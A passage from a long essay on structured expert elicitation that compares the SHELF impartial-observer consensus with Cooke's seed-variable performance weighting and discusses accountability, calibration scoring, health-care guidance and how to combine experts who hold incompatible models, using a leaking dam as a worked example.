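The agreement on the remaining quantity looks more like a bargain. The experts judged how often the new test would be positive in patients whom the standard test never diagnosed. One privately gave a vague distribution around the middle, one favored values below 50%, and one favored values above. The group settled on a single narrower peak, which Williams and colleagues call a "compromise" and count as an advantage over the vague distributions that the pools produced. But they don't report any argument that resolved the disagreement. A facilitator should have asked why three such different opinions turned into a single, fairly confident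 one.

The study also shows how crude a formula's weights can be. The experts had to answer four of the ten seed questions as a number of people in 100,000 instead of a percentage, and Expert 1's private answers to these were very different from the others'. Cooke's method therefore gave Expert 1 no weight in the final pool. Without those four questions, Expert 1 would have had the largest weight of the three, at 0.45. In the meeting, the experts discussed these four questions and their views moved closer together. The group could correct a problem with the scale and still listen to Expert 1 about the new test.

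None of this shows that the observer made a difference. The experts had no facilitator in the private round and said the extra explanation at the meeting was useful, so they may have improved partly because they understood the questions better. The researchers knew the answers to the seed questions and could have unintentionally influenced the group. They also kept the same type of question in both rounds to save time, which removed SHELF's main safeguard against haggling. Above all, the study had no comparison group that discussed the questions without hearing about the observer.

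### An experiment that could settle it

In 2019 O'Hagan called the comparison of whole protocols a neglected area of research. He explained that researchers would need to randomly assign many real experts to different protocols and repeat the comparison across enough quantities and occasions, which researchers considered impractical. The effect of the observer instruction is easier to test because it depends on how groups respond to an instruction and the participants don't have to be experts.

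Researchers could invent a claim, tell participants that similar claims are true 10% of the time, and put them into groups of four. In half the groups, all four members read the same study, which has a likelihood ratio of 9. In the other half, two members read that study and two read an independent one that is equally strong. Before discussion, every participant should arrive at about 50%. After discussion, the right answer is still 50% for the groups with one study but 90% for the groups with two.

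Half the groups of each kind would then be asked to state what a rational impartial observer would believe, and the other half would be asked only to agree on a probability. A group that bargains over its members' numbers would say about 50% whether it had one study or two. If the instruction works, groups told about the observer should give clearly higher answers with two studies than with one, and this gap should be larger than in the groups asked only to agree. If the gaps are the same, the instruction has changed only what the groups' answer is called.

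To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points between the two gaps, the experiment would need about 56 groups of each of the four types, or nearly 900 people. This assumes that the answers of similar groups have a standard deviation of 20 points. Recruiting that many experts would be hard, but recruiting that many online volunteers is feasible. The researchers could also give an additional set of groups O'Hagan's advice that the observer sees merit in every expert's opinion, to test whether this keeps groups near 50%.

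Researchers could test the materials cheaply on panels of language models before recruiting anyone. The models' answers might show whether the evidence file is badly written, but they would be poor evidence about people who have to keep working with a senior colleague afterward.

A smaller study with real experts could follow the motor neuron disease trial. Each panel would be randomly assigned to answer seed questions either for the observer or for itself. The facilitator would not know the correct answers.

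Organisations that already use SHELF have the private judgements and the agreed distribution from each workshop, so they could calculate, without any new experiment, how far each group ended up from the average of its members' private judgements. GSK had more than 30 such records by the end of 2016. If nearly all of its groups had settled close to the average, including those that discovered independent evidence or a mistake in somebody's reasoning, it would be hard to believe that the arguments had made much difference.

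## Who answers for the observer's distribution?

When a forecast is badly wrong, people want to know who was responsible for it. Each member of a SHELF panel can reply that the distribution was never their own belief, and the rational impartial observer who supposedly held it does not exist. Critics call this a lack of accountability. Accountability can mean ownership (a real person takes responsibility for the distribution), traceability (an outsider can follow how the panel reached it), or testing (somebody can check it against outcomes).

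A number can meet one of these demands and fail the others. A minister who announces a figure on instinct answers for it, but nobody can trace its basis. Anyone can test a weather app's forecasts without knowing how the company calculates them.

### Who owns the number?

Roger Cooke, the mathematician behind the performance-weighted pool, has his own answer to O'Hagan's question about whose probability an aggregate is. He says in an interview, *Building on Foundations* (Nane and Hanea, 2021), that his pool is the personal probability of any rational agent whose probabilities agree with it. This is true but doesn't identify an owner, because the same holds for any coherent distribution, including the observer's. His method's term for the pooled distribution is the "decision maker", although a formula produced it.

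Neither method attributes the number to someone who can be questioned, so real people have to share responsibility for it. On a SHELF panel, each expert can answer for her private judgement and for the claim that an observer could reasonably hold the final distribution. The facilitator can answer for how the meeting ran, and the client for choosing the panel and using the result. An expert who says "it wasn't my belief" can still be asked why she thought the distribution was reasonable.

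### Cooke's conditions for rational consensus

Cooke focuses mainly on traceability and testing. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, describe the goal as "rational consensus", in which the parties agree on a method for producing a distribution before they know the result. As in SHELF, they need not adopt the result as a personal belief. But anyone who later withdraws must show that the method violated a necessary condition for rational consensus, and can't withdraw merely because the result harms their interests.

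Cooke seeks agreement on the method because he doesn't expect people to agree on the answer. Cooke and Goossens (1999) write in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* that no rational mechanism can persuade people to adopt the same degrees of belief. SHELF experts, by contrast, see the observer's distribution before they agree to it.

Scrutability, which Cooke also calls accountability, is one of his four conditions for any method that claims to be scientific. It requires that all data, including the experts' names and assessments, be open to peer review, and that competent reviewers can reproduce the results. SHELF meets this only in part, because a reviewer can refit a curve to the group's stated probabilities but cannot reproduce the discussion that led to them. However, scrutability only ensures that the calculation can be repeated from the same data. A second panel using Cooke's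 method would have different experts and might reach a different distribution, just as a second SHELF panel might.

Empirical control requires quality checks on the experts' numbers against known facts. Without seed variables, SHELF fails this condition.

A neutral method must encourage experts to state their true opinions. An equal-weight pool of four experts does this poorly, because one of them can raise the result by 10 percentage points by saying 80% instead of 40%. In SHELF, an exaggerated private judgement has no automatic effect on the result, because the expert must still defend it in discussion. But SHELF does not reward honesty, and a persuasive expert may have far more influence in the discussion than a quarter of the weight would give them. Cooke's scoring rule is designed so that, over many questions, experts can expect their highest weight only by stating what they believe.

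It is unfair to judge experts before their results are in. SHELF does not weight them in advance, but the experts know each other's reputations when they decide whose arguments the observer would find persuasive. This is a concern because the volcanologist Willy Aspinall (2013), in his lecture slides *Expert Elicitation*, finds big discrepancies between the weights that a group of reservoir engineers gave one another and their performance on seed variables.

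### How seed variables become weights

Cooke's method treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019). For every seed variable and every quantity of interest, each expert states a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the intervals should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values in the long run.

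The analyst counts the share of the seed variables' true values that fell in each interval, s₁ to s₄, and compares these with the expected shares, p₁ to p₄:

D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

N is the number of seed variables. D is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would get a D at least this large by chance. The analyst reads this probability from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The first two rows below come from *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021), and the other two follow from the same formula. All four experts answered ten seed questions.

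| True values below the 5th percentile | From there to the median | From the median to the 95th percentile | Above the 95th percentile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The experts in the first two rows gave identical 5th and 95th percentiles. They differed only in four medians, which the second expert got exactly right. The method counts a true value equal to the median as lying in the interval below it, so the second expert scored 0.39, compared with 0.83 for the first. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between good scores.

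The third row shows a more serious weakness. This expert's 90% ranges missed four true values out of ten. A well-calibrated expert would miss that many or more only about 1% of the time, yet the score of 0.10 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Ten questions are too few to detect moderate overconfidence reliably, and Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.

Each expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and sets it to zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cut-off. Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does, because it varies far more between experts. Suppose the expert in the first row has an information score of 1 and the one in the last row has 2. Their products are 0.83 and about 0.004, so the first gets over 99% of the weight even without a cut-off.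 The analyst then uses the weights in a linear pool of the experts' distributions for the quantities of interest.

Low scores are common. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 scored below 0.05. Many of these experts had probably never had to express their uncertainty as percentiles, so their scores don't mean that they knew little about their subjects. But the scores should still worry a SHELF group, because an observer who takes such experts' ranges at face value will be overconfident too.

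### Does this make the result answerable to evidence?

Cooke argues that testing is possible whenever it makes sense to consult experts at all. Nobody needs an expert panel for the speed of light, which physicists have measured, and no panel has the expertise to judge the intentions of a god. Expert judgement is useful between these extremes, where a science exists but the quantity cannot practically be measured. In those cases, related measurements will be available to use as seed variables. For example, nobody can ethically measure a lethal dose in people, but toxicologists have measured lethal doses in animals.

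Aspinall used the method in 2003 to estimate how long old British earth dams would last once water began leaking into their cores. He described the study in a 2010 article in *Nature*, which the climate scientist Judith Curry reproduces on her blog. Several confident experts gave narrow ranges. More cautious experts, who expected the dams to last longer, did better on eleven seed questions, so they received more weight. Aspinall thinks the confident personalities would probably have dominated a group discussion. Some of the cautious experts were working engineers rather than academics, and the difference prompted further investigation.

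The scores can also show that a panel has failed, which a SHELF panel would have no way to find out. Louis Goossens and Cooke describe an example in *Expert judgement – Calibration and combination*, a conference paper from about 2005. In a European and American study of nuclear accidents, one panel judged how radioactive material moves through soil and plants. On its 31 seed variables, the performance-weighted and equal-weight pools both had calibration scores of only 0.001. Goossens and Cooke concluded that the evidence did not give the desired confidence in the results.

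It is harder to establish whether success on seed variables predicts success on the real questions. Cooke usually replies by describing two experts, one accurate and informative on the seed variables and the other wildly overconfident, and asking whether the client would give them equal weight. Few clients would, which shows that the scores are relevant but doesn't show that the weights are right.

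Better evidence comes from studies that set the weights on some seed variables and test the pool on the rest. Robert Clemen left out one seed variable at a time and found that performance weights beat equal weights in only nine of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Cooke objects that leaving out a seed variable raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it, which biases the test against his method. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the seed variables in 62 studies. According to Cooke in Nane and Hanea, performance weights won in 72% of the studies, and in 84% when the analysis used larger training sets and included more recent studies.

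Cooke's objection to Clemen is plausible, but it depends on the fact that removing a single seed variable can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of two or three. This is awkward for Cooke's own method, because it means the weights depend heavily on which questions the analyst picked. Researchers have later observed the quantities of interest in only some studies, so most of the evidence still concerns seed variables. The tests also compare Cooke's weights with equal weights, not with a SHELF group. They are therefore weak evidence against the rational impartial observer, though they are good evidence that experts differ in skill.

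### "Experts have interests"

Cooke's group makes one argument that seems aimed directly at the idea of an impartial observer. They argue that an appeal to impartial or disinterested experts will fail because "experts have interests; they have jobs, mortgages and professional reputations." They add that experts would still disagree even if someone could remove those interests.

Curry quotes the passage under the title "Rational consensus under uncertainty". The same words appear in Goossens and Cooke, who acknowledge taking part of their text from earlier work. That work includes a paper of the same title that Cooke, Kraan and Goossens gave at a Stockholm conference in June 1999. The 1999 paper is most likely the original source.

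The argument does not refute SHELF, in which experts are expected to disagree and are never claimed to be impartial. The observer has no personal stake in the outcome, but people who do have one still decide what the observer would think. An expert from a drug company, for example, can sincerely argue that any impartial person would be optimistic about the company's drug. Attributing the panel's distribution to an impartial observer may then make it look more neutral than the people who produced it.

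Seed variables don't solve this problem either. They can expose an expert who is overconfident about everything, but not one who answers them honestly and shades only the answer that affects an employer. Cooke accepts that experts could game the system, though he thinks it would be easy to spot. He recalls only one expert in all his group's applications whose business interests seemed to be influencing the answers. But a careful expert might escape notice, especially when nobody ever learns the true value.

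The experts' interests are a stronger objection to equal weights. If industry employs six of a panel's eight experts, an equal-weight pool gives industry three quarters of the weight, so the result may depend on who funds the most research. The impartial observer is better in principle, because an argument should count only once even if six experts make it.

### Compromise, census or rational consensus?

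Aspinall says an elicitation can aim for a political compromise, a census of scientists' views, or a rational consensus based on evidence. He says he follows Cooke and Goossens loosely, and his idea of political consensus is broader than theirs. For Cooke and Goossens, political consensus means weighting experts by the interests they represent, typically with equal numbers of experts from each stakeholder group.

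The observer should give a lone dissenter most of the weight if that dissenter has the best argument. A census of expert opinion would instead weight each view by how many experts hold it. For that purpose, Cooke and Goossens quote American seismic guidance under which one dissenter on a panel of five might get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5, because so few of their colleagues agree with them. The observer is also not meant to produce a political compromise, although a group that haggles will produce one, whatever it is called on the form.

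Rational consensus is the closest of the three, but Cooke and Goossens hold that it is not feasible without suitable seed variables, and that an analyst who lacks them should pursue one of the other aims. By their definition, an ordinary SHELF panel cannot achieve it. This seems too strict. If the panel learns in discussion that an expert has misread a study, and changes its answer for that reason, it is neither counting opinions nor striking a deal. But Cooke can fairly object that an outsider has no independent measure of how well the panel weighed the reasons.

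### What a SHELF record shows

SHELF's main defence is that it keeps records. The completed templates preserve the private judgements, the group's probabilities and the accepted curves, and the dossier shows what the experts had read. A critic can therefore pool the private judgements mathematically and check whether using the result instead of the consensus would change the decision. This would be impossible if the panel published only its consensus.

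The weak point in the record is its account of the experts' reasons. All the experts in the nuclear accident study wrote rationales for their assessments, and the project published them. A SHELF template has room for a summary of the discussion, but a summary can leave out the argument that changed people's minds, as the Horizon 2035 record did.

SHELF also labels the private judgements without naming the experts who made them, so a scientist in a company or a ministry can give an honest figure that would embarrass their employer. But if one of five experts works for the manufacturer, a reader can't tell whether the most optimistic judgement was theirs, and nobody can track that expert's accuracy across several panels.

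Cooke's condition on names appears to rule out this practice, but he and Goossens offer their own database to other researchers "appropriately anonymized". Letting reviewers see the names is different from publishing them. A SHELF client could do the same by keeping a confidential list that matches names to labels and showing it to an auditor. Experts would keep most of their freedom to speak, and the auditor could check whether the final distribution had moved towards the judgments of experts with a stake in it.

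### Could seed variables score the observer?

Cooke asks in his interview why practitioners of the Sheffield method would not try to validate their results against observations. The idea of the observer allows such validation. Cooke's software scores a pool as if it were another expert, and an analyst could score the observer the same way by having the group agree on distributions for seed variables. The motor neuron disease trial did this with ten questions.

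A reasonable belief can turn out to be wrong, so one bad miss would not show that the observer was irrational. But if true values keep falling outside the observer's 90% ranges, then either the panels describe the observer badly or a reasonable listener should have trusted the experts less.

The choice of score also matters. Cooke (2025) finds in *Wisdom or Madness* that experts' percentage errors are very fat-tailed, so a few enormous misses can dominate the average. Counting how many true values fall in each interval avoids this problem.

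The main obstacle is time. If a group needs 20 minutes to agree on each distribution, it will spend five hours on 15 seed variables before it answers any of the client's questions. Good seed variables are also hard to find. Hanea and Nane prefer questions from the same field whose answers will appear soon after the meeting, and they treat old results from neighbouring fields as a last resort. In one study of a parasite newly found in a species of oyster, the analysts had to ask about other pairings of parasite and oyster.

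An organisation that runs many workshops could spread the work by adding one seed variable to each. If its panels were well calibrated, about three of the true values would fall outside the observer's 90% ranges after 30 workshops. Seven or more would be a clear warning, because well-calibrated panels would miss that often less than 3% of the time. This would test the organisation's panels in general and could not certify any particular one, but it would give decision-makers the track record they need to assess a panel's testimony.

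### What health-care guidance asks for

Health-care agencies have had to take a position because expert judgement is so common in their work. A review of company submissions to NICE, which advises on treatments for the National Health Service in England, found it in 23 of 25. The UK Medical Research Council funded a project to set standard methods, published as a "reference case". *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 16 existing guidelines agreed on very little and that evidence for most choices was sparse.

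In their reference case for assessing new health technologies, Bojke and colleagues ask analysts to collect individual judgements from at least five experts, even if a group discussion follows, and then to pool those judgements. They also want the analyst to explore why the experts differ. They worry that striving for consensus could remove real differences, for instance between doctors who treat different kinds of patient. They accept that a group may need to agree on a distribution for early technologies, or for abstract quantities that nobody observes directly.

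They also cite their own experiment, in which participants who revised their estimates after seeing a summary of the group's answers were no more or less accurate than those who did not. This casts doubt on Delphi-style feedback but provides little evidence about SHELF, where experts hear each other's reasons as well as their numbers.

The reference case is strong on traceability but less demanding about testing. Bojke and colleagues want the report to document the methods, the experts' justifications and any conflicts of interest. They suggest that outside experts review the results, and consider it most important that the elicited beliefs suit their intended use, but they do not make seed variables compulsory. Leaving these optional is understandable when clinicians have little time, but outside reviewers may share the panel's mistakes.

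In 2024 a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, published further recommendations on elicitation protocols for health-care decisions in the journal *Value in Health*. The 2021 reference case already allows for the observer, since it accepts other methods if the analyst justifies them and tests how much they affect the result. A company that uses SHELF could therefore run its cost-effectiveness model once with the observer's distribution and once with a pool of the experts' private judgements. If the treatment is good value under both, the choice of method doesn't matter. If it is good value only under the observer's distribution, the company should have to explain which arguments justified the difference.

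## What can the observer believe when experts hold incompatible models?

Suppose a water company asks two engineers how many years its leaking old earth dam will last without repairs. Both think water is washing soil out of the dam's core. One trusts the flow gauge and expects the dam to last about two years, while the other thinks the gauge reads too high and expects three. They disagree about a number within a shared model. Both could accept two and a half years, and a better gauge would probably bring their estimates closer.

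Suppose instead that the second engineer thinks the core is sound and the water is passing through the rock underneath, so the dam should last about eight years. The engineers now hold incompatible models, meaning accounts of how the world works that cannot both be right and that give very different probabilities for the same outcome. A group looking for a middle figure would say five years, which both engineers reject because the dam will fail long before then if the core is eroding and long after if it is sound.

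A facilitator can find out which kind of disagreement a panel has by asking each expert what they would expect if the other's model were right. If each engineer accepts the other's estimate on that assumption, the two disagree only about where the water is going.

### Weighing the models

The rational impartial observer has heard both engineers and doesn't know which is right. For a Bayesian, the observer's distribution then follows from the laws of probability. If M₁ is the model with the eroding core and M₂ the one with the sound core, the probability density for the dam failing at time x is

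p(x) = P(M₁) × p(x | M₁) + P(M₂) × p(x | M₂)

Here P(M₁) is the observer's probability that the first model is right, and p(x | M₁) is the distribution for the dam's life if that model is right. Statisticians call the result a mixture.

The mixture has the same form as a linear pool. Hill notes that Bayesian model averaging, a popular statistical method for combining models, is essentially a special case of linear pooling. This counts against O'Hagan's complaint in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief, because someone unsure which of two models is right should hold such an average as their own belief.

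However, the weights in a linear pool are the experts' shares of influence, while those in the mixture are the observer's beliefs about the models. If three more engineers join the panel and repeat the first engineer's reasons, an equal-weight pool raises the first model's share from 1/2 to 4/5, but the observer has heard no new argument and so has little reason to change the mixture weights.

The observer also updates these weights on new evidence by Bayes' theorem. Suppose the first model gives a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for the dam's life with a mean of 2 years and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second gives one with a mean of 8 years and the same standard deviation. The observer starts with equal weights. Under the first model, the dam has only a 2.3% chance of lasting three years. If it does, the observer's probability for that model falls from 50% to about 2%, and the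 observer then gives the dam about a 2% chance of failing in the fourth year. If each engineer updates but the pool keeps their weights equal, the pooled chance is 50%, because the first engineer still thinks the core is eroding and now expects the dam to fail within months.

### How one curve can hide two models

At the start, the observer's distribution has two peaks with almost nothing between them. Its mean is 5 years. Its variance is 9.25, which is each model's own variance of 0.25 plus 9 for the squared distance between each model's mean and the overall mean. A single normal curve with the same mean and variance gives very different probabilities:

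| When the dam fails | Mixture of the two models | Single normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question was asked | 0.002% | 5% |
| Between 1 and 3 years | 48% | 16% |
| Between 4 and 6 years | 0.003% | 26% |
| Between 7 and 9 years | 48% | 16% |

The single curve assigns about a quarter of its probability to two years that both engineers rule out, and 5% to the dam having already failed. It could also lead the company to a bad decision. If the company plans to repair the dam in three years, the mixture gives a 49% chance that the dam fails first, while the curve gives only about 26%.

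A SHELF group could end up with a curve like this without making a mistake. The observer's quartiles are 2 and 8 years, and 5 years is a valid median. A normal curve fits those three figures exactly, yet it puts 18% of the probability between 4 and 6 years. The median and quartiles alone cannot distinguish two narrow peaks from one broad hump. A facilitator who suspects two peaks can ask for the probability of failure before 4 years and before 6 years, the two edges of the gap. The group should answer 50% to both, and no curve with a single peak can match both answers.

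SHELF's extension method could keep the two peaks separate. O'Hagan, who added it in version 4, describes it as a way to judge one quantity by conditioning on another. The same version has a template for discrete quantities, which can take only separate values. For the dam, the group could first state the observer's probability for each path the water might be taking, then judge how long the dam would last in each case. The formula above combines these judgments to give the client a distribution with both peaks.

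The engineers can complete the second step even if they never agree on the first. The record would also show the weights separately, so a reader who disagreed with the weights could change them without recalling the panel. But the method suits a dam better than a dispute between scientific theories. Somebody can dig up a dam to see where the water went, so a bet on the first model has a clear meaning. If nobody will ever find out which theory is right, a bet on one can't be settled.

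### Keith and Morgan against combining

Some researchers oppose combining judgements that come from different models. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, objects that combining judgements treats the share of experts who hold a view as the probability that the view is right. A school of thought can have many members because it is correct, but also because it is older, trains more students or has an easier model to run.

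Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with Keith on a well-known elicitation of climate experts. In his talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, partly based on his 2014 paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan says it is generally better to display the range of judgements than to combine them. If the experts use very different models of the science, he warns, the combined distribution may not adequately represent anyone's judgement. Morgan thinks an elicitation should show the range of responsible opinion in a field, so he chooses experts to cover all its major perspectives rather than to form a representative sample. It would be odd to then weight each perspective by the number of experts invited to represent it.

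*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river rehabilitation, reaches a similar conclusion. Its experts' judgements sometimes differed considerably, and it suggests that such differences may reveal schools of thought. If they do, it may be better to analyse separately how each set of judgements affects the assessment.

Keith's objection is strong against an equal-weight pool but weaker against the observer, whose weights need not depend on how many experts hold each view. The same is true of Morgan's point that the mixture represents nobody. Neither engineer believes the mixture, but it describes what someone who could not decide between them should believe.

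Morgan's firmest rule is that one should "definitely not" combine experts' distributions for use in a non-linear model, one in which equal changes to an input can have unequal effects on the output. This is too strict if there is only one uncertain input and the analyst keeps the mixture intact, because running the model separately for each engineer and then mixing the results gives the same answer as running it once with the mixture. The dam example shows that the rule is right if the analyst replaces the mixture with its mean or a smooth curve.

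Mixing the experts' views separately for each input can combine assumptions that cannot be true together. Suppose two schools disagree about five inputs, and a simulation picks each input independently from one school or the other with equal probability. On average, only one run in 16 will take all five inputs from the same school. The other 15 will describe a world that neither school believes in. The analyst can avoid this by having each run choose a school first and take all five inputs from it. Each input should therefore come with a record of the model behind it, which could easily be lost when each quantity has its own SHELF form.

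### Why somebody has to weigh the models anyway

A decision-maker who is shown the range of judgements still has to weigh them. Suppose repairing the dam costs £10 million and a flood would cost £100 million. The company will replace the dam in five years anyway, so the repair is worth making only if the core is eroding. If P(M₁) is p, waiting has an expected cost of about £100p million. The company should repair the dam if p is above 10% and wait if it is below. A manager who decides to wait is acting as if the first model had less than a 10% chance of being right, whether or not she states a number.

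The observer may also be badly placed to judge, like Ade, the policymaker whom Roussos imagines planning London's flood defences. If a panel gives Ade ten distributions and no weights, Ade has to weight them, which is the hardest part of the assessment, despite knowing less about the science than anyone on the panel.

Keeping the experts' distributions separate can also become unmanageable. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* accepts that it is sometimes reasonable to give a decision maker each expert's distribution. But it notes that a model of a treatment's cost-effectiveness has other structural uncertainties too, and fully analysing every combination may not be feasible. For example, ten inputs with two rival models each produce 1,024 combinations.

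These replies show that somebody needs at least a rough idea of the weights, but not that the weights should come from the panel or have to be precise. In the dam example, the manager only has to know whether p is above 10%.

Morgan describes a way for experts to weigh rival models. John Evans and colleagues developed it in the 1990s to study the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde. They built probability trees, in which experts judged how likely each rival account of a biological process was to be correct. Some of these processes involved how the body takes up and transports formaldehyde, and others involved its effects in the body.

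Suppose that, in a simplified tree, experts give a 40% probability that the chemical reaches vulnerable cells at low doses. If it does, they give a 50% probability that the damage is proportional to the dose and a 50% probability that there is a safe threshold. The chance that low doses cause cancer in proportion to the dose is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. A tree lets an expert on uptake and an expert on cell damage each judge the part they know, which is what Laura and Ray needed for the interest-rate question. It also replaces the vague question of whose model is right with narrower questions that evidence can address.

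### Can anyone justify the weights?

When two models have survived years of scientific debate, both often fit the existing data about equally well. Bayes' theorem then leaves the weights near their priors, and there may be little reason to choose one prior over another. If the observer weights the models equally, the result depends on how somebody lists them. If the second engineer describes two slightly different paths through the rock, there are three models, and equal weights give the eroding core 1/3 instead of 1/2. The probability that the dam fails within three years then falls from 49% to 33% without any new evidence about the dam.

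*Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a recent paper on structured expert judgement, largely dismisses this kind of worry. It argues that risk analysts have always worked with too little data and unvalidated models. On a subjective view of probability, there is no true distribution to be ignorant of, "only the quantification of subjective uncertainty". The paper warns that talk of "deep uncertainty" can become an excuse for returning to unstructured discussion.

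This is a good answer to someone who says the weights don't exist. Anybody can state a probability for the eroding core and bet on it. But a client needs a reason to rely on that probability beyond the fact that someone holds it. As with Ahmed and Beatrice's coin, the same 50% can rest on a lot of evidence or almost none, and a client might reasonably treat the two cases differently.

If two models have both predicted many past events, an analyst can weight them by how well they did. Even then, the analyst has to choose a scoring rule, and Roussos argues that this choice involves a hidden value judgement. For example, one model might miss a few disasters while another gives many false alarms, and which scores better may depend on how heavily the rule penalises each kind of mistake. There may be no past predictions to score for a single leaking dam or an event that has never happened.

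### When the right model is missing

The mixture formula assumes that one of the listed models is right. French quotes George Box's aphorism that "all models are wrong, but some are useful", and complains that many people work within their models almost without question. If Box's remark is literally true, every model has zero probability of being right. The observer can instead interpret a model's weight as the probability that it is the best available approximation. But then the distribution for each model should be wider than the one its supporters calculate, because even the best approximation has some error.

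A single weight may also be too crude for a model that is only an approximation, since a climate model can be good at temperature and poor at rainfall. Hill points out that existing methods for handling imperfect models still give each model the same weight on every question, a fault he also finds in pools of experts.

The panel may also have missed the right explanation. Suppose the observer keeps a 10% probability for some unknown cause of the leak and, for lack of anything better, spreads it evenly over the next 20 years. The probability that the dam fails between four and six years rises from 0.003% to about 1%, more than a 300-fold increase. The original figure therefore depended mostly on the observer's confidence that the list of explanations was complete.

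An observer who keeps some probability for an unknown cause can also learn that both engineers are wrong. If the dam fails after exactly five years, an observer with only the two engineers' models finds the failure equally improbable under each and stays at 50% for both, while one who allowed for a third possibility becomes almost certain that something else caused the failure. But no expert on the panel has a model of the unknown cause, so the 10% and the even spread over 20 years are both little more than guesses.

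An observer has good reason to assign some probability to all the experts being wrong. Morgan shows published estimates of the speed of light, including values that a group of physicists recommended after trying to allow for systematic errors. For more than two decades, the uncertainty ranges around those recommended values excluded today's best value. An observer who had listened to all of these physicists would probably have been wrong too, because the physicists shared an error.

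### Asking the disputants for the weights

In SHELF, the experts who judge whether each model is right have often built or defended one of the models themselves. Suppose each of five engineers gives their own model a 90% probability. If four of them favor the eroding core, the panel's average probability for it is 74%, and if four favor the sound core, the average is 26%. If the group starts its discussion from such an average, the client has decided the answer by choosing the panel, which brings back Keith's objection.

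Experts may still have good reasons for rejecting a rival model. Morgan often conducts his interviews with a junior colleague who has recently reviewed the literature but has no reputation or professional stake in the field. When the colleague points out that an answer conflicts with another group's work, the expert sometimes admits forgetting that work. More often the expert knows the work but distrusts it, for instance because the expert doubts how the group calibrates an instrument. An observer would want to hear that reason and the other group's reply.

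One could divide the work between two panels. Supporters of each model would judge what to expect if that model is right, since they know it best. A second panel of people from neighbouring fields, with no model to defend, would hear both sides and state the observer's weight for each model. This is much closer to the observer's position than asking the disputants to imagine it. However, the second panel would know less and might be swayed by the better speaker.

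The disputants could also agree on what new evidence would mean before anyone knows the result, when it is easier to be fair. Suppose both engineers accept that cloudy water below the dam would be eight times as probable if the core is eroding as if it is sound. If the water turns out cloudy, the first engineer's probability that the core is eroding rises from 90% to 99%, and the second's rises from 10% to 47%. They still disagree, but both probabilities are now far above the 10% at which the repair becomes worthwhile.

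### Separate distributions and sets of probabilities

If a panel can't justify a single set of weights, its simplest option is to report each model's distribution separately, as GSK did when its experts disagreed about whether doctors would manipulate a trial's entry criteria. This helps the client most when the report also states the weight at which their decision would change, which is 10% for the dam.

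Separate reports can also help decision-makers find actions that make sense under both models. Keith cites a paper by Lempert, Schlesinger and Bankes, in the same issue of *Climatic Change*, on adaptive strategies for cases where nobody knows the costs or the benefits. For the dam, one such strategy would be to trace the water with dye before deciding on the repair. Suppose the dye test costs £0.5 million and reliably shows which model is right. The expected cost is then £0.5 million plus £10 million times p. For any p between about 0.6% and 95%, this is cheaper than either repairing immediately or waiting. Engineers who put p at 90% and 10% should both recommend the test, so the company doesn't need the observer's weight. In a 2014 paper, Morgan similarly recommends elicitation only when even the best available research won't give decision-makers enough knowledge in time.

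If the client does need weights, the panel could state a range for them. Philosophers and statisticians represent such a range as a set of probabilities, each of which the evidence permits. EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* allows for this and notes that most elicitation methods can produce bounds on a probability instead of a precise figure. If the observer's weight for the eroding core is between 20% and 60%, the repair is the better choice at every value in the set. If it is between 5% and 60%, the better choice depends on the value, and the company needs a further rule. It might choose the action with the least bad worst case, which here is the repair.

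Sets have a technical weakness when the panel knows very little. A completely noncommittal panel might report a range of 0% to 100%. But no evidence can change a probability that starts at exactly 0% or 100%, so the range stays the same however many tests the company carries out. To learn anything, the panel has to exclude the extremes, and it may have no better reason for stopping at 1% than it had for choosing 50%.

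### Hill's confidence aggregation

Hill addresses this problem by asking how confident people are in their probabilities. Each person has nested sets of probabilities, one for each level of confidence. The sets grow as the level rises, because people can rule out fewer probabilities when they have to be surer. Someone might think that the probability of an eroding core is 90%, be fairly confident that it is above 70%, and be very confident only that it is above 30%.

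To combine several people's views, Hill looks for positions they can share after setting aside the beliefs they hold with less confidence. Suppose the two engineers give these probabilities for the eroding core:

| Confidence | First engineer | Second engineer | Where they overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 10% | Nowhere |
| Moderate | 70% to 100% | 0% to 40% | Nowhere |
| High | 30% to 100% | 0% to 60% | 30% to 60% |

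The engineers contradict each other at the first two levels, but their high-confidence beliefs are compatible. Hill treats the overlap as a consensus position. The engineers need not give up the same amount. If only the first engineer retreats to the high-confidence level, the overlap is 30% to 40%. This compromise differs from bargaining over numbers because what each engineer concedes depends on how firmly they hold it.

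Hill links the level of confidence required to the importance of the decision. A company might install a cheap gauge based on a tentative judgement but demand much more confidence before leaving a town at risk. Here the whole 30% to 60% range is above the 10% threshold, so the company can justify the repair without deciding which engineer is right. Roussos adapts a related confidence approach for insurers who must make decisions using several conflicting hurricane models.

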